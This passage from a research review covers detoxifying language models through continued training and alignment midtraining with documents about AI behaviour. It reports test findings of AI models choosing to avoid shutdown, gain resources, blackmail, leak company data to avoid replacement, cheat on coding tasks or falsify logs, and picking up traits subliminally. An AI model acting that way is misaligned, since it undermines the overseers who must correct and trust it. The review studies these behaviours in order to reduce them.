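Park and Rudzicz also trained a second copy of GPT-2 on toxic documents and, during generation, reduced the probability of any word that this copy was likely to produce. On its own, this lowered the original model's toxicity only to 29.5%. Combining it with training on the least toxic 5% lowered toxicity to 5.8%.

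### Larger models change less

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment on five models of 126 million to 530 billion parameters. All five had been pretrained on the same corpus and were about equally toxic at the start, with a toxicity probability of 57% to 59% over the full set of prompts. After three passes over 150,000 clean web documents, that probability had fallen by 20 percentage points in the smallest model, 16 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 10 in the largest.

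Part of the last difference may come from the largest model's learning rate, which was half that of the others. But the drop had already shrunk from 20 points for the smallest model to 14 for the 8.3-billion-parameter one, and those two used the same rate. Han and colleagues found that larger models also forget less of their old text when trained on the same amount of new text. Larger models may change less in a short training run, in their tendencies as well as their knowledge.

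Wang and colleagues reduced toxicity further by having each model write its own training text. Each model produced 100,000 documents, and the team kept the less toxic half. With a third as many documents as in the web text, toxicity fell to 30% instead of 37% in the smallest model, and to 43% instead of 49% in the largest. But the largest model's general performance also declined more. Its perplexity rose from 6.27 to 7.86, compared with 7.32 after web text, and its average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 64.6% to 62.6%, compared with 63.4%. Two further passes lowered its toxicity to 39%, but accuracy dropped to 58.8%. These tasks mostly test reading and common sense, so they are weak evidence about stored facts.

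Cleaner text did not always lower toxicity more. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on online comments that people had marked as non-toxic raised its toxicity from 59% to 61%. Those comments were more toxic on average than the model's own unprompted writing, with a mean score of 0.17 compared with 0.12. The team also generated a corpus from a single very mild prompt. Its mean score was 0.0004, but training on it lowered toxicity only to 52%, probably because it covered so few kinds of context.

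One experiment helps distinguish suppressing toxicity from erasing it. Wang and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained only small added layers, called adapters, on clean web text. In the largest model, this lowered toxicity to 49%, the same as updating the whole model, with less damage to perplexity. The original weights were unchanged, so the drop can't have come from erasing anything in them. A drop of the same size after updating the whole model is therefore not evidence of erasure.

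### What remains after a toxic prompt

If the gradient argument is right, clean text should reduce toxicity less in contexts that the filter removes, such as quarrels. The raw figures seem consistent with this, since toxicity probability stays much higher after toxic prompts. But it also starts much closer to its maximum there, so a fair comparison requires converting the figures back to q, the toxicity rate for a single continuation.

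The comparison also needs a model that never trained on the toxic documents. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, a large web corpus, after filtering it at several thresholds. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. The table compares the model trained on that 22% with GPT-2 and three of Wang and colleagues' models after continued training on non-toxic text.

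| Model and treatment | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Fall in q | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Fall in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued | 88% → 59% | 57% | 48% → 23% | 60% |
| 126 million, continued | 88% → 72% | 39% | 48% → 28% | 49% |
| 1.3 billion, continued | 90% → 79% | 31% | 51% → 33% | 44% |
| 530 billion, continued | 88% → 82% | 18% | 51% → 39% | 30% |
| 1.4 billion, filtered from scratch | 87% → 41% | 73% | 44% → 17% | 68% |

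The falls in q are rough estimates, because the conversion treats all prompts in a group as equally risky, which they aren't. Still, they suggest that training on clean text reduces toxicity even in quarrels, which that text leaves out. In GPT-2, toxicity fell almost as much after toxic prompts as after other prompts. In the three larger models given continued training, it fell less after toxic prompts, as expected from the argument, and the relative gap was widest in the largest model. Training from scratch on filtered text produced no such gap. The prediction therefore holds only to a degree, because the two kinds of context share enough weights for the improvement to spread, though not always in full.

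In the 530-billion-parameter model, toxicity fell quickly at first with little change in perplexity, then fell more slowly while perplexity kept rising. The early phase is consistent with a gradient that shrinks as toxic text becomes rarer.

Gehman and colleagues suggested that the remaining toxicity might come from memorized pretraining text, or from toxic examples being harder to unlearn. These can't be the whole explanation, because the strictly filtered model still produced toxic text after 41% of toxic prompts. Even that model continues in the tone of its prompt, and a filter that scores whole documents lets some rude sentences through.

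A comparison of unfiltered models supports this. About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, compared with 0.6% in C4. Without a prompt, the model trained on C4 had a toxicity probability of 16%, about half GPT-2's 33%. After toxic prompts, the two models' probabilities were almost equal, at 87% and 88%. So some of the toxicity that remains after continued training on non-toxic text would be there even if the model had originally seen far less toxic text.

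### Toxicity and factual knowledge in the same run

The experiments described so far were done before post-training became the usual way to keep assistants polite. Researchers kept studying continued training on chosen text, but they moved away from simply removing documents. They also began to report scores on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many academic subjects, which tests factual knowledge better than perplexity does.

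Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, designed synthetic text to push a model away from toxicity. They first trained a copy of GPT-2 XL, a larger GPT-2, on hate speech. Then they generated text from the original model, favoring words that it considered more likely than the hateful copy did. The score for a text x is

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x)

If the two models' weights differ only slightly, this score is high when a training step on x moves the weights in the opposite direction to training on hate speech. The method therefore selects text only by its effect on the weights. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three newer models on the selected text.

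In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite hate speech while preserving as much of the meaning as possible. As it wrote, they lowered its scores for words to which a small model trained on hate speech gave high scores. They generated several versions of each text and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similarity to the original. Then they trained the same three models on the rewritten corpus.

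Both methods continue training on added documents. Both teams measured toxicity probability with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of often subtly toxic statements about social groups, and scored the output with a different classifier, Detoxify. The table shows results for the kinds of prejudice that the hate speech covered. The UniDetox results use the higher of two learning rates.

| Model | UniDetox: toxicity | UniDetox: MMLU | Rewritten corpus: toxicity | Rewritten corpus: MMLU |
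|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 78% → 28% | 34.4% → 30.2% | 79% → 16% | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 60% → 33% | 39.3% → 34.0% | 59% → 13% | 39.3% → 35.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 58% → 29% | 41.7% → 36.3% | 59% → 16% | 40.9% → 38.6% |

Toxicity fell by tens of points and MMLU accuracy by one to five, but the models had little accuracy to lose above the 25% that guessing gives. After UniDetox, LLaMA-2 fell from 16.7 points above chance to 11.3, losing a third of its margin, and OPT lost 45%. The models lost less accuracy with the rewritten corpus, which is better evidence that toxicity changes more readily than knowledge, since the three models lost between 14% and 29% of their margins while toxicity probability fell by at least 73%.

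Some of the accuracy loss occurred even without detoxification. As a control, Lu and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary text from GPT-2 XL that was not steered away from toxicity. LLaMA-2's toxicity barely moved, from 58% to 57%, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 37.8%. That was a loss of about four points, compared with five and a half under UniDetox. Most of Falcon's loss also appeared in the control, but OPT lost only 0.2 points there, compared with 4.2 under UniDetox. The team chose the control's settings separately, so the comparison only roughly separates the effect of detoxification from that of further training.

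Taken alone, one LLaMA-2 run would suggest that knowledge changes more readily than dispositions, the reverse of what was expected. At the lower learning rate, UniDetox reduced the model's toxicity only from 58% to 55%, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.3%. But the model had probably not forgotten that many facts. It was trained to imitate text from a much weaker model, which may have made it worse at answering exam questions.

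The control also shows that what the model learned from the text mattered more than the absence of insults. Ordinary GPT-2 text and the UniDetox text were both very clean, with average Detoxify scores of 0.008 and 0.003, but only the UniDetox text made LLaMA-2 much less toxic.

Rewriting might work for a related reason. It gives a model civil text about the groups that the hate speech attacked, whereas a filter would remove the subject along with the abuse. Google DeepMind found a similar difference between replacing responses and dropping prompts. But Shao and colleagues did not train a model on the corpus with the toxic texts removed. Rewriting the texts by instruction alone also reduced GPT-2 XL's toxicity only from 54% to 48%, whereas adding a step that suppresses particular words reduced it to 26%.

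Some of the drop in toxicity may come from the models' writing becoming more repetitive. The proportion of distinct word pairs in LLaMA-2's continuations fell from 0.42 to 0.24 under UniDetox and from 0.41 to 0.21 after training on the rewritten corpus. If the 25 continuations of a prompt resemble one another, the chance that at least one is toxic falls even when the average continuation is as toxic as before.

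### How far to trust the scores

In several of these experiments, the same classifier selected the training text and scored the model's output. Gehman et al. and Wang et al. used Perspective for both, and Shao et al. used Detoxify. A model could therefore learn to avoid text that the classifier scores as toxic, which isn't quite the same as avoiding toxic text.

Wang and colleagues checked this by asking people to rate the worst continuations from 19 models. The average human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the classifier ranked the models well, but it exaggerated the improvement. After training on clean web text, the smallest model's Perspective score fell from 0.56 to 0.44, while its human score fell half as much, from 0.42 to 0.36. The largest model's Perspective score fell by 0.07 and its human score by only 0.02.

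Other scoring errors make detoxified models look more toxic than they are. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with high toxicity scores. They also note that stopping generation after 20 tokens can cut off a harmless word so that it looks like a swear word. In the most heavily detoxified model that Wang and colleagues tested, most raters considered about 34% of the supposedly toxic outputs harmless. The highest toxicity score they found in the pretraining corpus, 0.993, went to an advertisement for a cleaning company in Hertfordshire.

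Perspective also misses real toxicity. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (*Critical Perspectives*, 2023) built a benchmark of toxic language that such tools often miss and found serious failures in several categories. A model trained on text filtered with Perspective could still produce those forms of abuse, and a test that uses Perspective would not reveal them.

The older toxicity measurements used Perspective API, which Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. Those measurements cannot be repeated after December 31, 2026, which Perspective's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Perspective's developers also changed the model over the years, so small differences between a score from 2020 and one from 2022 may not reflect a difference in toxicity.

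### The dialects that a toxicity filter removes

A biased classifier also affects what the model can do. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic online comments and compared the result with three methods that steer or filter the output instead. Perplexity on harmless tweets rose for those in white-aligned English, but it rose disproportionately for those in African-American English and those with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

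The labels cause this problem because annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it attacks. A filter trained on such labels removes harmless text by and about these groups, so a model that continues training on the rest sees less of it. According to Xu and colleagues, longer training makes the problem worse. When they gave the models the beginnings of tweets in African-American English, all the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject. For example, given the start of a tweet about confronting a disrespectful man, the model with continued training added a remark about wearing a dress in one's sixties.

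The switch from comments to tweets explains some of the rise in perplexity, but it would not alone explain why the rise was larger for some groups. Welbl and colleagues found that training from scratch on filtered text also reduced coverage of marginalized groups and their dialects, so the problem is not specific to continued training. Wang and colleagues saw a more even effect when they trained a model on its own filtered writing, with perplexity rising by about 9% to 10% for each ethnic group they tested. However, they tested on Wikipedia sentences about people from those groups, so their result is little evidence about dialect.

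A filter meant to make the model less toxic also made it worse at understanding one dialect of English. A relearning test could have shown whether the model had lost that ability or only assigned the dialect a lower probability.

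## Do persona and alignment tendencies move when documents are removed or added late?

A short run of continued pretraining that includes documents about how AI systems behave can change how a model behaves as an AI assistant, at least on multiple-choice questions. No published study appears to have tested whether removing such documents late in training has a similar effect. Indirect evidence suggests that removal would have much less effect, because training on text that never mentions AI probably does little to change a model's predictions about how an AI would act.

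In that respect, these tendencies are more like facts than toxicity, since few documents mention whether an AI system would resist being shut down.

### Training on more or less text about AI

Language models are trained on novels, news stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model that then has to act as an AI may imitate those descriptions. Researchers call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that goes against what the developers or users intended. Tice and colleagues tested the idea on their 6.9-billion-parameter models by changing only how the training text described AI.

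They measured the result with 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action is tempting because it would help with almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. They asked the models every question in four wordings and with the two actions in both orders.

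For the filtered model, a keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with other text from the same corpus. The filter flagged any document that used a term such as "RLHF", named an AI company or a film villain such as HAL 9000, or combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". Two more models trained on all the original text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. For each of the 2,671 questions based on blogs and podcasts, language models wrote thousands of news stories, papers and film plots in which an AI faced a similar choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

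Before any post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the blog and podcast questions. The filtered model chose it on 31%, and the model trained with documents about aligned AI on 9%. On the textbook questions, the figures were 40%, 22% and 6%. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate to 51% on the blog and podcast questions but had no effect on the textbook questions.

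Filtering from scratch therefore seems to have helped, but it's hard to say which documents caused the harm because the filter removed neutral descriptions of AI as well as alarming ones. Some of the drop may also reflect how the models handle multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model was the most inclined to choose an option because of its position. A model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%, since each action is listed first half the time, so a strong position bias would pull the unfiltered model's rate up towards 50% whatever its tendencies.

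Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their aligned documents often show an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it. The filtered model was trained on hardly any text about AI systems facing that choice, so it has learned neither why the misaligned action might be tempting nor why to reject it. This fits the gradient argument.

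### Adding the documents late

The team also tested adding the documents only late in training. In one pair of runs, they added 500 million tokens of synthetic documents during midtraining only. In another, they finished the ordinary training and then continued it for a billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half replayed from midtraining. At their batch size, that continuation took about 240 weight updates.

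The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column gives this share for the blog and podcast questions again, after every model had gone through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

| Text about AI | Blog and podcast questions | Textbook questions | Blog and podcast questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Filtered from scratch | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
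| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Aligned documents in late continuation | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned documents in late continuation | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

Tice and colleagues did not run a control continuation on a billion ordinary tokens, but their two late continuations can serve as controls for each other because they were equally long and replayed the same kind of data. One ended at 0.9% and the other at 73.5%, so nearly all of the difference must come from what the added documents described.

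Before post-training, documents added late had a larger effect than documents spread throughout training, although the model read only an eleventh as many tokens of them. Post-training removed that advantage: the model given aligned documents throughout then chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them in late continuation. Adding them in midtraining did noticeably worse than either, for no obvious reason. There was only one run of each kind, so this could be chance.

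The misaligned documents made the post-trained model less misaligned than the unfiltered one when they were spread throughout training (27% compared with 35%), but more misaligned when they were added late (46%). The team suggests that post-training may correct a model more easily if it was exposed to bad behavior early. If so, an experiment that adds documents late can mispredict even the direction of the effect they would have early in training.

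The added documents were also very close to the test. If the team spread the 500 million tokens evenly, each blog or podcast question had roughly 250 documents about a similar dilemma. The models also improved on the textbook questions, which shows that they learned more than the answers to particular questions, but both sets of questions concern the same kinds of risk. The team also tried less closely related text, adding 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal artificial companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did. On a general personality test, even the targeted documents hardly changed traits such as openness and extraversion.

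### Would removing documents late do anything?

All of these late runs added documents. No published study appears to have continued pretraining with text about AI filtered out and nothing added. The experiment would only require training two copies of the unfiltered checkpoint, one on a billion filtered tokens and the other on a billion unfiltered tokens.

The difference between the two copies would probably be small. The filter flags about 9% of the data, so the copies would differ in roughly 90 million tokens, compared with the 500 million that the late continuations added. The replacement text would be about other subjects, so it wouldn't show an AI having to make a choice or provide evidence that it chooses well.

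Tice and colleagues combined filtering from scratch with late continuation by adding the aligned documents to a model that had never read most of the text about AI. Before post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 2.8% of the time, slightly worse than the 0.9% of the unfiltered model given the same documents. After post-training, the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one without a system prompt (11.9% compared with 15.2%), no better when the prompt called it an AI assistant, and worse when the prompt called it helpful, honest and harmless (12.4% compared with 9.4%). Filtering seems to add nothing reliable once the aligned documents are there. This doesn't mean that filtering is useless on its own, since the unfiltered model given those documents already erred only about 1% of the time before post-training, which left almost no room for improvement.

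Another experiment by the same team comes closer to testing what happens when documents are left out. They trained the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of general multiple-choice questions and Python programming, unrelated to the tested dilemmas. All the models kept making misaligned choices at roughly their starting rate, whether that rate was high or low. The data was narrower than ordinary web text and formatted as conversations, so this wasn't continued pretraining on filtered text alone, but it is the best available hint of what that would do.

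Tice and colleagues first reported, in the version they posted in December 2025, that about 120 million tokens of similar training seemed to return the unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents to their rates before post-training. After testing with much more data, they withdrew the claim in a footnote and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". This is a good reason to be cautious about small differences between single runs.

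The study is also limited because it had models choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The models were too small for more realistic tests, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning, which larger developers use heavily. The aligned documents also did not protect a model against bad examples later. All four main models became broadly misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice.

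### Knowledge in the same models

The same runs give some information about factual knowledge. After post-training, the unfiltered model scored 53% on MMLU, and the version with aligned documents added in late continuation scored 47%, losing about a fifth of the 28 points above chance. On PopQA, another test of factual recall, they scored 11% and 10%. Misaligned choices fell from 35% to 15% between the same two models.

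The loss on MMLU is probably not a general effect of continued training. The late continuation with misaligned documents scored 52%, and adding aligned documents late to the filtered model lowered its score only from 53% to 52%. But the unfiltered model that received aligned documents in midtraining also scored 47%, so the loss may not be due to chance.

These figures are consistent with tendencies changing more readily than knowledge, but they don't show whether models forget what the new text omits. Half of each continuation was replay, which protects old knowledge. The exams cover general subjects, and the team did not test facts specifically left out of the new text.

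### Larger models and more realistic tasks

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same kind of documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AI and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

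On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than Tice and colleagues found. All three also chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models did. On the textbook questions, the differences between the three models were even smaller.

The effect mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. OpenAI used seven tests of chat behavior, one of which replays real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five. The model trained on misaligned documents did better on a sixth, which tests concern for human well-being, and the model trained on aligned documents did better on the seventh, a blackmail test. In agentic tests, where a model acts over several steps and might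 cheat on an impossible coding task or falsify a log, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

Copies of the model trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well on every chat test as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misalignment may make the issue more salient to the model, however the story ends. If so, filtering out stories of misbehaving AI could also remove something useful. The company also warns that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

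Other teams have had better results when fine-tuning supported the documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a model spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on conversations that followed the spec. In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on documents that explained the same cheese preferences in different ways. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The documents determined what each copy learned from these conversations, with the first coming to prefer cheaper art and transport and the second taking more pro-American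 positions on politics.

The team then tested 32-billion-parameter models as email agents in a company. Each model was shown information that it might be replaced and could try to prevent this through harmful actions, such as leaking company data. Training on both the documents and the conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Training on either one alone reduced the rate much less. A strong alternative, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning about the spec, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%.

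Li and colleagues averaged these results over four training runs, which makes them more reliable than most results in this area. They also found that the documents reduced the number of example conversations needed by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5 and 60 for Qwen3 when the examples contained no written reasoning. But Qwen3 reached nearly zero harmful actions without the documents when it was trained on enough examples that did contain reasoning. The documents may therefore matter less to a developer that can do a lot of post-training.

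Google DeepMind tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. The team listed good traits, then generated documents describing a world in which Gemini has them and conversations in which the assistant shows them. Four tests then put the model in situations unlike those single-turn conversations. In one, the model played a therapist while another model played a client trying to get delusions confirmed. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying to provoke a lapse.

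The conversations improved behavior on all four tests, by what the team describes as mild to significant amounts. The documents improved it on most of the tests, often adding to the gain from the conversations, and general abilities stayed roughly level. Before that, however, the team spent many weeks getting no benefit from the documents and often saw severe losses of capability. They think starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because training a finished assistant on documents damaged its ability to chat and use tools.

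*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on synthetic documents about a constitution improved behavior on new agentic tests in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), and that the effect could persist through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's negative result therefore doesn't apply to all large models. The documents also differed, since OpenAI used fictional scenarios and the more successful studies used explanations of what the model should value.

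### Stating a value without acting on it

Added documents can teach a model what its values are supposed to be before they change what it does. Google DeepMind asked its Gemini models open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched the list of traits the model was meant to have. Training on documents improved these answers much more than training on conversations alone. But the first models trained on documents could recall the traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

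In this case knowledge changed more readily than disposition. This doesn't contradict the gradient argument, which is about text that leaves something out. A document reporting that Gemini is honest trains the model directly on that statement, but to become more honest, the model must also apply the statement to itself in conversations unlike the document.

Baines and colleagues found an even larger gap between stating and acting. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by following a charter that shares out work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of replayed data. After instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. In new cases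 where the fair crew was not the cheapest, the model chose the fair crew 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The team then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to contradict the documents. The charter model's rate of fair choices fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's rate of cheap choices fell from 92% to 46%. Yet the charter model could still recite the charter about as well as before, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making money.

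The disposition and the knowledge came from the same documents in the same model, which makes the contrast striking. But the 164 examples directly taught the model the opposite choice and did not teach it a different charter. The team also observed what the model chose by default but asked it directly for the rules, so it may have kept more of its old motive than its choices showed.

A related experiment used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller model for correct assignments, again in cases where the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew. When it could not reason first, training on the charter documents raised its rate of fair choices by only 8 percentage points over a control, compared with 34 points after supervised fine-tuning. This may help explain why the effect faded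 in OpenAI's model.

The documents also worked less well for rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. In a separate test, those examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about all seven raised GLM's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. When Baines and colleagues replaced documents showing dispatchers applying those two clauses with an equal amount of general description, the improvement shrank in both models. Much of the effect of added documents may therefore come from worked examples, which a filter-only continuation can't supply.

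### Early documents against late ones

If late documents worked as well as early ones, researchers could use short continuations to study pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared timing more carefully than Tice and colleagues did, because their early and late models trained on the same amount of added text. They inserted comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read and judges it against a written constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

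One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on these comments throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another was trained on them only in the final stage. All the models then had identical post-training on conversations written in the same persona.

Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, but less well for shaping values. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with early comments chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. The early-comment model also ranked truthfulness and justice as its most important values, while the late-comment model and a model trained without comments both ranked learning and creativity highest. The gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a small experiment would have made timing look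 unimportant.

Minder and colleagues also trained a model that learned nothing from harmful documents, which is a form of from-scratch filtering. It had the same top values as the unfiltered model and resisted jailbreaks less well than any model trained on the comments. Only Tice and colleagues' filter changed the models' choices, perhaps because it targeted text about AI, while Minder and colleagues' filter targeted harmful content in general.

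The two studies disagree about late additions, and the reasons aren't clear. Tice and colleagues' late documents described AI systems facing dilemmas much like those in the test. The comments in the other study responded to ordinary web pages, so the model had to generalize from them to an AI's choices. When that study's researchers used ordinary assistant replies in post-training instead of ones written in the persona, the early comments no longer helped much on the dilemmas. They also had only one run of each kind, so part of the 19-point gap could be chance.

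The best time to start a safety intervention may depend on how the model is tested. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, started interventions such as removing and rephrasing harmful text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust models, especially after harmless fine-tuning. When the generation method steered towards safe text, starting at 0% worked better. Even the latest start left 40% of pretraining for the intervention, which is far more training than a typical continued pretraining run.

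A model's values can weaken when later training leaves them out. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, and all the models then made worse choices on the dilemmas, though those with early comments still did better than the rest. The success rate of simple jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from post-training brought it back to about 2%. Tice and colleagues had seen no such decline after training on programming and multiple-choice questions, but the chemistry training was more disruptive. It left the models unable to answer with a single letter, so Minder and colleagues had to change how they scored them.

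Leaving out text can therefore change a model's disposition, but here the model lost good behavior that post-training had recently taught it. People who leave out bad text hope that doing so will improve the model's behavior instead.

### Dropping examples from fine-tuning data

The most direct evidence about removal comes from supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, published in June 2026, traces most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. Deleting fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait may not remove the trait. In the experiments described earlier, Google DeepMind found that deleting the relevant prompts barely reduced blackmail or confusion about the date, while replacing the responses to those prompts removed both.

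In three of the seven possible explanations the team started with, the cause lies outside the responses, in pretraining or in the choice of prompts. The experiments are evidence against all three for blackmail and date confusion, because both traits depended on which model had written the responses.

Another explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. Anthropic reported in 2025 that traits could pass through filtered data this way, and that neither AI classifiers nor manual inspection reliably detected them. But the effect did not occur when the teacher, which writes the data, and the student, which trains on it, had different base models. For example, data from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed traits to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student.

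Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause of the failures in Gemini because the student, Gemini 3 Flash, and the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, started from different weights. When Google DeepMind used Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 as teachers, the student's blackmail and date confusion again tended to follow the teacher's. However, the student was less confused about dates than its teachers and resorted to blackmail more often.

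The model might also recognize from the data that it is Gemini and adopt whatever pretraining taught it about Gemini. The simplest version of this explanation is doubtful because the traits didn't change together. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, became weaker when the prompts changed but hardly depended on the teacher. That leaves the two earlier explanations, which are that the filter may miss milder examples of the trait or that the model may infer a general character from all the responses.

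Both would make filtering difficult. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which mildly favors the idea of an inferred character. Blackmail came from many parts of the data. In one run, it increased noticeably with Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts, all of which either Gemini or Olmo had refused. These responses were less than 1% of the examples, and someone looking for blackmail would have had no obvious reason to remove them.

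The same problem could arise in continued pretraining, because a filter can easily miss mild examples in web text and a model can infer what a writer is like from documents on any subject. Subliminal learning should matter only when developers use synthetic text from a closely related model, since most web pages don't come from a model with the same base weights.

Even simple habits of style can persist after obvious examples are removed from the training data. In its study of Gemini's traits, Google DeepMind found that more than 20% of the synthetic conversations used in one stage of training opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise, and a similar share opened by validating the user's feelings. The team filtered out each kind of conversation in turn before repeating that stage. Verdict openings fell only from 52% to 41% of the model's responses, and validating openings from 26%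 to 20%, so both remained about four-fifths as common as before.

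## What happens to facts and hazardous know-how when training continues without them?

Over a short run of continued pretraining, a model keeps most of the general knowledge that its new text never mentions. It does lose some individual facts, most likely those that appeared in its training data only a few times, in a single wording, or long ago. Much hazardous knowledge probably fits that description. But no published study appears to have tested this directly by continuing an ordinary model's training without the hazardous documents and measuring its knowledge of them before and after. The best available evidence comes from studies of forgetting in general and from models that were never trained on the documents.

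### Counting lost answers one by one

Most studies of forgetting compare a model's average exam score before and after further training. A model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same average, so Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions instead in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened.

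On a multiple-choice test, some of those changes are luck. The team assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, luck alone should turn this share of all questions from right to wrong:

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

A model that scores 60% both times on a four-option test would therefore seem to forget about 5% of the questions by chance. Harmon and colleagues subtracted this chance forgetting from the raw count. They applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks. They called forgetting low if it affected under 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that.

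| Stage of training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate in every category | Few outside the specialty |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate for general knowledge and high for culture | Many in mathematics and logic |
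| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Few, except in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed, and high in some models trained only on code | Mixed |

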